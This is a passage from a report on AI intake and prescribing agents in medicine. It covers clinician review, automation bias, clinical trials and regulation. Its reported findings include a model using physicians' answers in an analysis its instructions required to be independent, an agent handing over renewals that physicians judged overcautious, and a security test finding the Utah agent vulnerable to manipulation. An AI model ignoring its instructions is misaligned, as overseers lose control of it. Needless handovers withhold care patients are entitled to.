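- 9,500 are correct. Clinicians read 7,125 of these and introduce an error into about 71.

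The total is 346 wrong reports, or about 3.5%, so review has removed less than a third of the errors. In general, if the agent's error rate is *e*, the share of reports read is *r*, the share of errors caught is *c* and the share of correct reports spoiled is *s*, then

final error rate = *e*(1 − *rc*) + (1 − *e*)*rs*.

The next table halves each kind of failure in turn and leaves the others as they were.

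| Change | Final error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.46% |
| Clinicians leave 12.5% of reports unread instead of 25% | 3.21% |
| Clinicians spoil 0.5% of correct reports instead of 1% | 3.11% |
| Clinicians miss 20% of the errors they read instead of 40% | 2.71% |
| The agent errs in 2.5% of cases instead of 5% | 2.11% |

Improving the agent lowers the error rate most, because it leaves fewer errors for clinicians to catch. Among the changes to review, the most effective is catching more of the errors in the reports clinicians read. Having clinicians read every report would lower the rate only to 2.95%, because they would still miss 40% of the errors and would introduce errors into more of the correct reports. This ranking depends on the starting figures. If clinicians read only a fifth of the reports, halving the unread share would lower the rate more than halving the share of errors they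 miss.

The calculation assumes that clinicians are as likely to read a wrong report as a correct one, which is probably too optimistic. When an agent mistakes an emergency for a routine case, its report goes among those that a busy doctor will read last.

### When review makes good output worse

As an agent improves, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more chances to introduce errors into correct reports. At the rates above, review adds more errors than it removes once the agent's error rate drops below about 1.6%. If the agent erred in 1% of cases, review would raise the final error rate to 1.3%.

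Experiments give this argument some support. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) found that physicians who used an LLM performed worse than the LLM alone. Reviewers of g-AMIE's cases also made its diagnoses worse more often than they improved them. A developer could reasonably ask why clinicians should have the final say if their edits lower the score.

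The scores count every error equally, although missing a stroke does much more damage than removing an unlikely diagnosis from a list. If catching an error prevented ten times as much harm as spoiling a report caused, clinician review would remain worthwhile until the agent's error rate fell to about 0.2%.

Another answer is that vignettes suit the model because they already contain the facts it needs. With a real patient, the summary may lack the decisive fact, and a clinician can phone the patient to ask for it. Neither answer proves that review helps, but both are reasons not to remove review based on vignette scores.

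Comparisons with unaided clinicians are more encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites reviews and meta-analyses published that year in which clinicians with an LLM did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis, though the effects varied widely and the risk of bias was substantial. These results favour giving clinicians an LLM, but they do not show that clinicians improve its output.

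### Designs that keep judgement independent

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested the obvious remedy for automation bias, which is to ask clinicians for their own view before showing them the AI's. The trial involved 70 US physicians, who used a customised GPT-4 between December 2024 and January 2025. Those who worked alone first averaged 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's opinion and revising their answers. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, which was not significantly different from 82%, but they did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9%.

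This result is only weak evidence against the remedy, because the trial was a poor test of it. The AI alone scored about as well as either group, so physicians mostly gained by agreeing with it, and its advice contained no planted errors. Working alone first might matter much more when the advice is wrong. It slowed physicians only slightly, by an average of 57 seconds per case.

The clinician's view should also stay hidden from the model until it has finished its own assessment. Everett and colleagues saw signs that the AI was using the physician's answers in its supposedly independent analysis, even though its instructions forbade this. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published hospital cases and 21 configurations of eight models. When the prompt included a clinician's differential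 diagnosis that lacked the right answer, the models listed the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

Good input from a clinician raised the figure by 20.4 points, partly because the models copied it. An intake agent avoids copying clinicians if it writes its report before any of them comment. But if a doctor types "probably anxiety, do you agree?" into the same system, it may repeat her opinion. Lopez and colleagues tried telling three models that the clinician was unsure, and this restored the lost accuracy in all three.

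Clinics could also withhold the agent's diagnosis, at least until the doctor has read the history. A trial that Chitla, Cui and Li (2026) registered as *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics* comes close to testing this with real patients. Patients at specialty clinics in China answer questions on a tablet before they see the physician. The trial randomly assigns each visit to one of three arrangements:

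- ordinary intake with no AI report
- an AI summary of the complaint, history and earlier tests
- the same summary with a proposed diagnosis and plan, in the form of a complete draft note.

The researchers planned to measure how long the consultation took, how accurate the physician's final diagnosis was, and whether the physician used, edited or discarded the draft. Comparing the second and third groups should show the effect of the proposed diagnosis. The study was due to end on 3 April 2026, and its registry entry had no results in May.

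With about 150 planned visits, 50 in each group, the trial may be too small to give a clear answer. If physicians were right in 80% of visits with both kinds of report, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 15 percentage points between groups. The plan also includes no deliberate errors, so the number of wrong drafts will depend on how often the system fails.

Linking each statement in the summary to the patient's own words would allow the quick check that Sorin and Klang suggest. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* supports such links indirectly, reporting that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. An explanation differs from a link because it gives the doctor another reason to accept the summary without giving her the patient's words to check it against. Explanations did not protect the clinicians in Jabbour's study, and *AI Consilium*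 cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which LLM-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

An experiment directly supports warning clinicians about doubtful cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six vignettes with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light based on the average judgement of three LLMs from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

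The trial tested these cues together, so it can't show which of them helped. The researchers also created the errors by deliberately changing ChatGPT's advice, and three other models had a fair chance of recognising those changes. If all the models share a mistake, the light will be green, which could make the doctor check less carefully than she would have without it. A stricter version hides doubtful advice, and *From model failure to system harm* cites a strategy of this kind that reduced automation bias by selectively withholding recommendations.

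A clinic can measure its own catch rate by planting test errors among the real reports, much as airport security inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans. The system would have to reveal each planted error as soon as the reviewer approved the report, before anyone acted on it. The clinic would also need to plant many errors to get a precise estimate. If a reviewer caught 12 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, while 60 of 100 would narrow the range to 50% to 70%. The errors should include omissions and cases that look routine, since a reviewer who catches every absurd dose may still miss a symptom left out of the report.

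All these designs take time, which many clinics hoped the agent would save. *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that speed, a physician with 50 reports in a shift, about the number of inquiries that Guan and colleagues describe, would need almost four hours. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted messages and reports that nearly all drafts needed edits in live use and that measured time savings were inconsistent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes research suggesting that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than they would writing the reply themselves.

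If a clinic sets aside no time for review, its reviewers will probably skim. It could instead reserve hours for review and limit how many reports each clinician checks in that time, then lower a clinician's limit if she starts to miss planted errors towards the end of a shift.

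## What have trials in clinics shown about harm?

To learn whether patients come to harm, researchers have to study real patients, because a reviewer who misses a planted error in an experiment injures nobody. Several teams have now done so, but they mostly measured time, satisfaction or agreement with doctors.

### Harm and its substitutes

A harm outcome records something bad that happened to a patient, such as death, severe distress, a stroke treated too late or an unnecessary operation. Serious harms are rare in primary care and can take weeks to come to light, so researchers often measure a substitute they expect to rise and fall with harm.

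Each of the substitutes in this table can improve while harm gets worse.

| Substitute outcome | How harm could rise anyway |
|---|---|
| Fewer emergencies missed by the agent | Clinicians come to trust it and catch fewer of the rest |
| Correct diagnosis on the agent's list more often | The cases it still misses are the dangerous ones |
| Shorter consultations | The doctor skips the question that would have exposed an omission |
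| Higher patient satisfaction | The agent reassures people who are ill |

Missed emergencies are the measure closest to harm, because the patient is already in danger. Satisfaction is probably the furthest from it, since patients often can't tell good medical advice from bad.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE with patients of a large primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center from April to November 2025. The team released a preprint in March 2026, and *The Lancet* published the results in October.

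Patients chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE told them which diagnoses were possible and, if they asked, what the doctor might do next, presenting both as topics to raise at the appointment. g-AMIE, the version in the simulated trial, withheld all individualised advice. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 encounters, then on Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become too slow.

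In this human-on-the-loop arrangement, one physician watched each patient's chat with AMIE live on a shared screen. The physician had to stop the chat if there was an immediate concern that someone would come to harm, if AMIE caused the patient serious distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. After each chat, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors. The study had no comparison group.

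Of the 114 people who started the chat, 100 finished it. Seven dropped out because of technical problems or departures from the protocol, five because the system failed, and two because they turned out to meet the exclusion criteria. Two of those who finished never had their appointment, which left 98 for the analysis. In the preprint's most direct measurement of harm, the team checked the records of these two people and found that both had seen their doctor later and had not been harmed by the missed visit.

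### What the supervisors did

The supervisors did not stop any of the chats, but they corrected some. Press coverage of the *Lancet* paper, in TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* and Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google’s special chatbot shows a strong future*, reports one hallucination and five interactions in which supervisors clarified or added clinical information.

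The preprint reports only three such remarks and describes each. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming.

The wrong date was probably harmless. The other two remarks matter more because they supplied a red-flag question and safety-netting, which an unsupervised agent would have to provide itself. If the first patient had been seriously ill, the same gap could have led to an injury. Five interactions in 98 is about 5%, and the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. The absence of safety stops therefore does not mean that the supervisors were unnecessary. Libnanews' *AMIE* makes the similar point that removing the physician would change the conditions that produced the result.

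One of the doctors who later saw the patients rated AMIE "somewhat harmful". According to TechTarget, a patient seemed more anxious after AMIE listed lymphoma, a blood cancer, as a possible diagnosis. A doctor might have suspected lymphoma too, but waited for a test result before mentioning it. This kind of harm comes from sharing the list of possible diagnoses with patients, so making the list more accurate might not prevent it.

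### Who was left out

The study included few of the patients whom an intake agent is most likely to harm. Clinic staff had already judged that no participant needed emergency care, and each participant had a single complaint. The team excluded anyone with a known pregnancy or a mental health complaint. Participants also had to be adults registered at the clinic whose primary language was English. They needed a laptop or desktop computer because the supervisor could not watch a chat on a phone. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits during the study period, but only 39% of participants gave their age as 50 or older.

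AMIE therefore never had to send anyone to an emergency department, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that its ability to do so with real patients has not been studied. Patients also knew a doctor was watching, which may have made them more cooperative than they would be alone at home.

The two people who met the exclusion criteria passed screening because the complaint in their records was not the one they wanted to discuss. During the chat, one turned out to have a concern related to pregnancy and the other a mental health concern. The team removed both from the study, as the protocol required.

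In ordinary use, these two people would have kept talking to an agent that nobody had tested for their problem. Many clinics would use the same kind of booking entry to decide who may use an agent, so a scope limit based on it would have let both through. They were only two of 114, but the safety results, which cover 98 patients, leave them out. In AMIE's favour, the conversations revealed their real concerns before the appointment, while a doctor still had time to prepare.

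### The diagnoses

Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's record and settled on a final diagnosis. Two of them then checked whether AMIE's list included that diagnosis or something very close. It was among the first seven suggestions for 88 of the 98 patients (90%), among the first three for 73 (75%), and first for 55 (56%).

We can learn little about harm from the 90% figure without knowing what the other ten patients had. One missed cancer could do far more harm than ten missed sprains. AMIE's confidence would not have helped to identify those ten patients, because it rose during the conversations whether or not its list of diagnoses was right.

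The 90% may also be slightly too high. The doctors received AMIE's list before the visit, and for 52 patients the final diagnosis rested on clinical judgement without a confirming test. If a doctor adopted one of AMIE's suggestions and wrote it in the record, the reviewers could have counted AMIE as correct. AMIE did somewhat worse on the 46 diagnoses that a test had confirmed, which fits this explanation. But the difference was not statistically significant, and those cases may have been harder.

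Physicians also rated treatment plans from AMIE and from the patients' doctors without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in safety, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. Neither the patients nor their doctors saw AMIE's plans, so the safety ratings of those plans reflect the physicians' opinions rather than patient outcomes.

### The unread transcripts

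Doctors filled in a survey after 60 of the 98 visits. In 16 of those surveys (27%), they said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary beforehand. So they had read one or the other before at least 44 visits (45% of the total). The share would be 84% if they had also done so before all 38 visits without a survey, but doctors who had read nothing were perhaps less likely to fill one in.

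Some of the reasons were practical. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so staff had to store each transcript securely and email it. When a resident (a doctor in training) saw the patient, only the resident received the transcript, not the senior doctor who had to oversee the plan. A clinic could fix both problems with better software. However, these handovers were supervised by a research team that wanted them to work, and an ordinary clinic would not have staff following up on each transcript.

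For the 44 visits where the doctor had read the material, it was rated helpful for preparation in 33 surveys and was reported in 25 to have definitely or probably changed what the doctor did. Nobody assessed whether those 25 changes were improvements. A change could be helpful, such as asking about a symptom that AMIE uncovered, or harmful, such as no longer looking for other causes because AMIE had named a likely one.

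### What a clean record in 98 patients can show

Even if safety stops measured harm perfectly, 98 patients would be too few to rule out a worrying rate of harm. If each patient has a probability *p* of a harmful event, the chance of seeing none in 98 patients is (1 − *p*)⁹⁸.

| True rate of harm | Chance of no events in 98 patients |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 2% | 14% |
| 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.7% |

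If about 100 patients have no harmful events, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% by the usual 5% standard. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of patients. At that rate, about 44 of the clinic's 1,452 urgent visits during the study would have involved a harmful event. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 consecutive patients without one.

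This upper limit applies only to patients like those in the study and only when a physician is watching, so it doesn't cover an agent working on its own.

Brodeur and colleagues conclude that conversational AI "can be safe in patients presenting with most urgent care complaints". That is a fair statement of what is possible under close supervision, but "most" is generous for a study that screened out emergencies, pregnancy and mental health. Google's Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, are more careful about benefit and state that the study supports no quantitative claims of efficacy because it had no controlled comparison. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the work and employs many of the researchers, so a repeat by an independent team would be valuable.

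### PreA in China

PreA is an LLM chatbot that takes a history from a patient or caregiver before a specialist visit and writes a report for the specialist. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, researchers randomly assigned 2,138 people at two medical centres in China to use PreA on their own, use it with help from staff, or go without it as a comparison group. They analysed data from 2,069 of these people, who saw 111 specialists.

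Sorin and Klang report that consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes for those without it, a reduction of about 29%. The first group also rated communication with the specialist as easier (3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44) and found the specialist more attentive. Specialists judged PreA's reports more helpful than the control group's.

The control reports in that last comparison contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any competent history would have been more helpful, including a short note by a nurse. Patients also knew whether they had used a chatbot, which may have influenced how they rated the visit.

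PreA saved time for specialists but not for patients. Patients spent about 3.5 minutes with PreA, so the chat and the consultation together took 6.6 minutes instead of 4.4. A specialist who sees 50 patients in a day would gain a little over an hour. Patients might be safer if she spent that time on complicated cases. If the hospital used it to book more appointments, any benefit would be better access to care.

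Shorter consultations are also ambiguous evidence about safety. Specialists may have saved time by not repeating questions that PreA had already asked. But the reports also suggested diagnoses and tests, so automation bias, where specialists accept suggestions without checking them enough, could have shortened the consultations too. Average times can't separate these explanations, but one way to do so would be to measure how often specialists reached the right diagnosis when PreA's suggestion was wrong.

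None of these outcomes measures harm, and the trial was probably too small to detect a difference in harm between groups. If the three groups were about equal, each had roughly 690 patients. If serious harm affected 1% of patients without PreA and 0.5% with it, the researchers would expect about seven cases in one group and three or four in the other, and would have at most about a one-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

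PreA's handover was also unusually favourable. The specialist had the report before speaking to the patient, and then met the patient in person.

### Other studies with a clinician close by

An earlier randomised trial in China, with 2,164 participants, tested an LLM that helped nurses answer questions at a hospital's outpatient reception. A nurse was present throughout, and the outcomes were mainly satisfaction and the quality of the answers. The trial is more relevant to the history of these systems than to the evidence on intake, because the task was to answer reception questions.

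In one trial, Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan, gave patients medical advice in text conversations. Brodeur and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that such advice is feasible and generally safe when physicians oversee it. A physician had to rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes. That is much faster than a review the next morning, but a patient with chest pain who read a reassuring reply could still wait 15 minutes for a correction.

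Brodeur and colleagues also cite a trial of Therabot, a mental health chatbot. Staff monitored all of its responses and contacted patients when a response was inappropriate or raised an immediate safety concern. As with Mo, they seldom intervened. This could mean that the chatbot was safe or that staff missed problems. The researchers could have checked for missed problems by having a second clinician read a random sample of conversations without knowing whether anyone had intervened.

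Smaller studies of intake provide even less information about harm. Sorin and Klang describe a non-randomised study in which Spine-GPT produced more complete histories on an 18-item checklist. The patients were already at a specialty clinic, so somebody had narrowed down their problem. In the pilot of ChatGPT-4 in a children's emergency department, the histories did not inform clinical decisions, so an error in one was very unlikely to have harmed a child.

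The table compares the four main studies.

| Study | Design | Supervision | Main outcomes | Evidence about harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | One group, 98 patients analysed | Physician watched every chat, and a clinician saw the patient afterwards | Safety stops, quality ratings, diagnosis | No stops, but several corrections and one report of anxiety |
| PreA | Three randomised groups, 2,069 patients analysed | Specialist saw every patient soon afterwards | Consultation time, communication | None from these outcomes |
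| Nurse–LLM reception | Randomised, 2,164 participants | Nurse worked alongside the model | Satisfaction, quality of answers | None from these outcomes |
| Mo | Trial of a medical advice chat | Physician rated each reply within 15 minutes | Quality and safety of the conversations | Few interventions |

Services already in use have far more patients than any of these trials. Hippocratic AI's published figures for Polaris, for example, cover escalation errors that the company's own reviewers classed as harmless, but a reviewer who has only the call cannot know what happened to the patient the following week. A health service could find out by linking an agent's conversations to later hospital admissions and deaths. If 0.1% of the people an agent advised to stay at home had an emergency within a week, 100,000 such conversations would yield about 100 cases for clinicians to examine. Some of those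 emergencies would have happened whatever the agent advised, so the service would need a similar group of patients for comparison.

### How large a trial of harm would have to be

Suppose researchers want to know whether some safeguard reduces the rate of harm from *p*₁ to *p*₂. The standard formula for the number of patients in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

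The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the reduction if it is real. Detecting a small effect takes many patients because the difference is squared in the denominator, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

| Harm without the safeguard | Harm with it | Patients needed in each group |
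|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | About 430 |
| 2% | 1% | About 2,300 |
| 1% | 0.5% | About 4,700 |
| 1% | 0.75% | About 21,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | About 47,000 |

A trial would need about 9,400 patients to detect a fall in the rate of harm from 1% to 0.5%, more than four times as many as in the PreA analysis. Only about 70 of those patients would come to harm, and the result would depend entirely on how those 70 were divided between the groups.

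A real trial would probably need more patients. A doctor who reads an agent's reports for some patients may start to ask the others the same questions, which makes the two groups more alike. Researchers can avoid this by randomising doctors or clinics instead of patients, but patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. With 50 patients per doctor, even a correlation of 0.01 between their outcomes raises the number needed by about half, to roughly 7,000 patients in each group.

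A trial can be smaller if it recruits higher-risk patients, such as people over 70 with a new symptom, or uses a more common outcome that is still closely linked to harm. Sorin and Klang propose such an outcome for intake agents, the share of patients whose main symptoms or concerns are missing from the record or wrongly described in it after the interview. Researchers would first ask every patient in both groups, in the same neutral words, what they wanted to discuss.

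This outcome would have captured the two AMIE patients whose recorded complaint was not their real concern. It is also practical to measure. In a study of 224 patients and 20 family physicians, cited by Sorin and Klang, patients listed their concerns before the visit, and fewer concerns went unaddressed when the physician asked whether there was "something else". About 430 patients in each group would be enough to detect whether an agent reduced the share of missing or wrong complaints from 10% to 5%. A forgotten mole and forgotten chest pain would count equally under this measure, so researchers would need to count urgent concerns separately.

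### The same agent with and without handover

None of these trials compared two groups of patients using the same agent, with a clinician receiving the case in only one group. Every AMIE patient had a supervisor and was due to see a clinician. In the PreA trial, patients in all three groups saw a specialist, and the two groups that used the chatbot differed only in whether staff helped them with it. Physicians checked Mo's replies, and the reception nurses were present with or without the LLM. These designs can show what an agent adds to a clinician's care, but not how much harm the clinician prevents.

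A direct test would be hard to justify for anyone who might be seriously ill, because half the patients would have only the agent. It might be acceptable for a narrow group with minor complaints, but harm would be so rare among them that the trial would have to be very large. A developer who wanted to prove that dropping the handover was safe would also need a large trial. If harm affected 1% of patients in both groups, ruling out an increase of half a percentage point would take about 6,200 patients in each group, again with 80% power.

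Some designs come close without depriving anyone of care. The agent could record its advice before the clinician sees the patient, with nobody acting on it. Researchers would compare that advice with the clinician's decision and the patient's outcome eight weeks later. This would show which of the agent's errors the clinician caught and which correct advice she overruled. It would not show what patients would have done with the advice, and the study by Bean and colleagues suggests that they often act on something different from what the chatbot told them.

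Researchers could also let every patient talk to the agent and see a doctor, but send the agent's report to only half of the doctors. In interviews conducted by Brodeur and colleagues, patients said they used AMIE to organise their thoughts, and doctors said these patients arrived better prepared. Some of an intake agent's benefit may therefore come from preparing the patient, even if the doctor never opens the report. The PreA trial cannot separate this benefit from that of the report, because patients without the chatbot also had doctors without a useful report.

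A third option is to vary how long cases wait for review. A clinic could randomly assign low-urgency cases to review within an hour or by the next morning, provided that anyone with a red flag went straight to a clinician in both groups. This would test how much the risk of harm depends on the wait. The trial would add little risk, because many clinics already have both delays, depending on when the patient writes.

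## What may a medical chatbot do without a clinician?

Clinics and regulators have to decide what an agent may do alone long before anyone has run a trial large enough to measure harm. They can start by asking, for each action, what evidence would justify it and how someone could undo a mistake.

### A scale of autonomy

| What the agent does alone | Evidence it would need | How someone could undo an error |
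|---|---|---|
| Collects facts | How often real patients' main symptoms are missing or wrong in its record | A clinician asks the patient again before deciding anything |
| Gives general information | Specialists' ratings of its answers, with unsafe answers counted separately | The service sends a correction, if it can reach the patient |
| Advises on urgency | Missed emergencies among real users, including those it told to stay at home | Safety-netting, and a call back within hours |
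| Suggests a diagnosis | Final diagnoses weeks later, with a list of the serious ones it missed | A test or appointment that could prove it wrong |
| Orders or prescribes | Injuries, compared with those from ordinary prescribing | A pharmacist refuses, or the patient has only a short supply |

Each row gives the agent more of a clinician's job, but the danger doesn't rise steadily down the table. A wrongly prescribed acne cream will probably cause a rash. Advice to wait three days could leave the woman with the numb hand disabled for life if she is having a stroke. Advice about how soon to seek care therefore needs stronger evidence than some kinds of prescribing. No consumer chatbot has that evidence, since the main test of ChatGPT Health used written cases and did not follow any patients.

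A clinic could let its agent raise the urgency of a case on its own but let only a clinician lower it, because a missed emergency usually does more harm than a false alarm. The nurse protocols have a similar rule.

Prescribing also covers several actions. When an agent renews a prescription, a clinician has already made the diagnosis and the patient has taken the drug for some time. Changing a dose or starting a new drug involves more judgement, which is why Utah began with renewals.

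### What the US regulator covers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency now interprets that exemption. The CITI Program, a training organisation, explains the exemption's four criteria: the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, must support a clinician's decision without directing it, and must let the clinician see the reasons for a recommendation.

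The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so an intake agent that writes a report for a doctor might qualify, but a chatbot that advises patients directly does not.

Urgent cases are harder to classify. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA says clinicians may be unable to review the reasons for a recommendation independently when a decision is time-critical, but it has not defined "time-critical". The same agent's report could fall outside the exemption if it flags a possible stroke and inside it if it describes a mild rash.

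The guidance does not address patient-facing tools, as Covington also points out. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) adds that neither it nor the wellness-product guidance issued the same day specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented both as promoting AI innovation. The FDA will ease enforcement for some software that gives a clinician a single diagnosis or treatment, as National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports. This may worsen automation bias, because a doctor who sees only one suggestion has nothing to compare it with.

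The FDA may also choose not to enforce device rules against software that counts as a device. Under the 2022 version of its policy on mobile medical apps, the agency did not intend to enforce those rules against symptom questionnaires that list possible conditions and advise when to see a provider. That policy dates from when such tools used fixed checklists, and an LLM that writes its own questions is a rather different product.

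### How a stated purpose keeps a product outside the rules

Whether device rules apply to a product depends heavily on its intended use, which its maker largely decides. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* advises companies that want to stay under the wellness policy to keep their claims, design and marketing strictly about wellness, and to avoid features that imply diagnosis or medical management. A maker can describe a chatbot as providing "information" for the same reason. Two products could then give identical advice about chest tightness, but only the one sold for diagnosis would have to meet device rules.

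Regulators have good reason to consider a product's purpose, since a medical encyclopaedia shouldn't become a medical device because a sick person reads it. But a chatbot, unlike an encyclopaedia, can ask a user how long her hand has been numb and then tell her what to do. OpenAI's disclaimer for ChatGPT Health states what the company intends, not how people use the product. In US law, a disclaimer doesn't always settle whether a product is a medical device, since regulators can also consider how the company promotes and designs it.

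The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), takes a similar approach. In 2023 it said that an LLM built or adapted for a medical purpose was likely to be a device, and that a general-purpose model whose developer made no medical claims was unlikely to be one. In 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, whether software counts as a medical device also depends on its intended purpose, but the rules are strict for software that does. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa, which requires assessment by an outside body. It is in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death.

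The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, and its list of high-risk uses includes triaging patients for emergency care. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits and remain aware of automation bias. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

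### US state laws

States license doctors, so they also decide who may practise medicine. Some have begun to restrict what an AI system may do or claim.

- California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health to disclose this and explain how to reach a human. A message needs no disclosure if a licensed provider has read and reviewed it.
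- California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI products from using titles or phrases that suggest a licensed professional is giving the advice.
- An Illinois law of August 2025 bars AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own. Licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work and some supporting tasks.

Under AB 3030, a doctor skimming a message for five seconds can be enough to remove the only sign that a machine wrote it. The patient then has less reason to question the message, even if the doctor missed errors in it.

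### How the Utah pilot works

Utah has gone furthest in the other direction by agreeing not to enforce some of its laws. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

The agent may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a treatment plan. The drugs it may renew include common ones for blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives and some blood thinners. It may not renew controlled substances or injections.

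To renew a prescription, a patient first proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The agent checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that records which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, symptoms and recent changes in health. If it approves the renewal, the prescription goes to her pharmacy, labelled as coming from an AI system.

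Physician review loosens in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every renewal before the pharmacy receives it.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician checks every decision afterwards.
3. After that, physicians check 5–10% of renewals each month.

Some accounts of these phases differ from the contract. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review), for example, reports that physicians check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would mean far more review than the contract requires. The contract names several measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the agent, but sets no score the agent must reach before review becomes less strict.

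The agent hands a case to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer dose or schedule, the patient's answers conflict, the case is complex or falls outside guidelines, or there are signs of a complication from the drug. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a handover at any time. At the start, however, if the agent can't match the photograph to the patient or read the prescription, it tells her it can't help and gives her an email address for technical support. Someone who has run out of a heart drug needs a pharmacist or a doctor at that point.

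### What the pilot has found

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months after launch, reports no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. Results for the first five months came out in May 2026. The approximate counts per 100 requests below are based on the percentages in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

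| Agent's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second approved | 4 |
| Renew | Neither approved | 2 |
| Hand over | Physician agreed | 19 |
| Hand over | Physician found it overcautious | 9 |

Of the renewals the agent recommended, 97% were approved by at least one physician. That figure is somewhat inflated, because a second physician reviewed only the cases the first had not approved, which could raise the figure but not lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information the agent had gathered. If the agent never asked about a new symptom, they could easily have agreed with a bad decision. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

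The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the agent as often as with one another. This is encouraging, but reviewers may also agree most of the time when they are hurried.

The pilot was still in its first phase when these results appeared, so they probably cover fewer than 250 patients. Even if none of 250 patients had a serious injury, the true rate of serious injury could plausibly be as high as about 1.2%, and that would be with a physician checking every renewal. No results have yet been published for the agent working alone.

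In its proposal to the state, Doctronic cites an earlier study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its agent's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study. Because it covered only urgent care, it did not test whether a long-term drug was still right for a patient.

A third-party security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate manipulation. The state judged that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the agent from dispensing controlled substances. But ordinary patients may also mislead the agent without any technical skill, for example by not mentioning a dizzy spell because they suspect that reporting it will delay tablets they need.

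### The dispute over missing records

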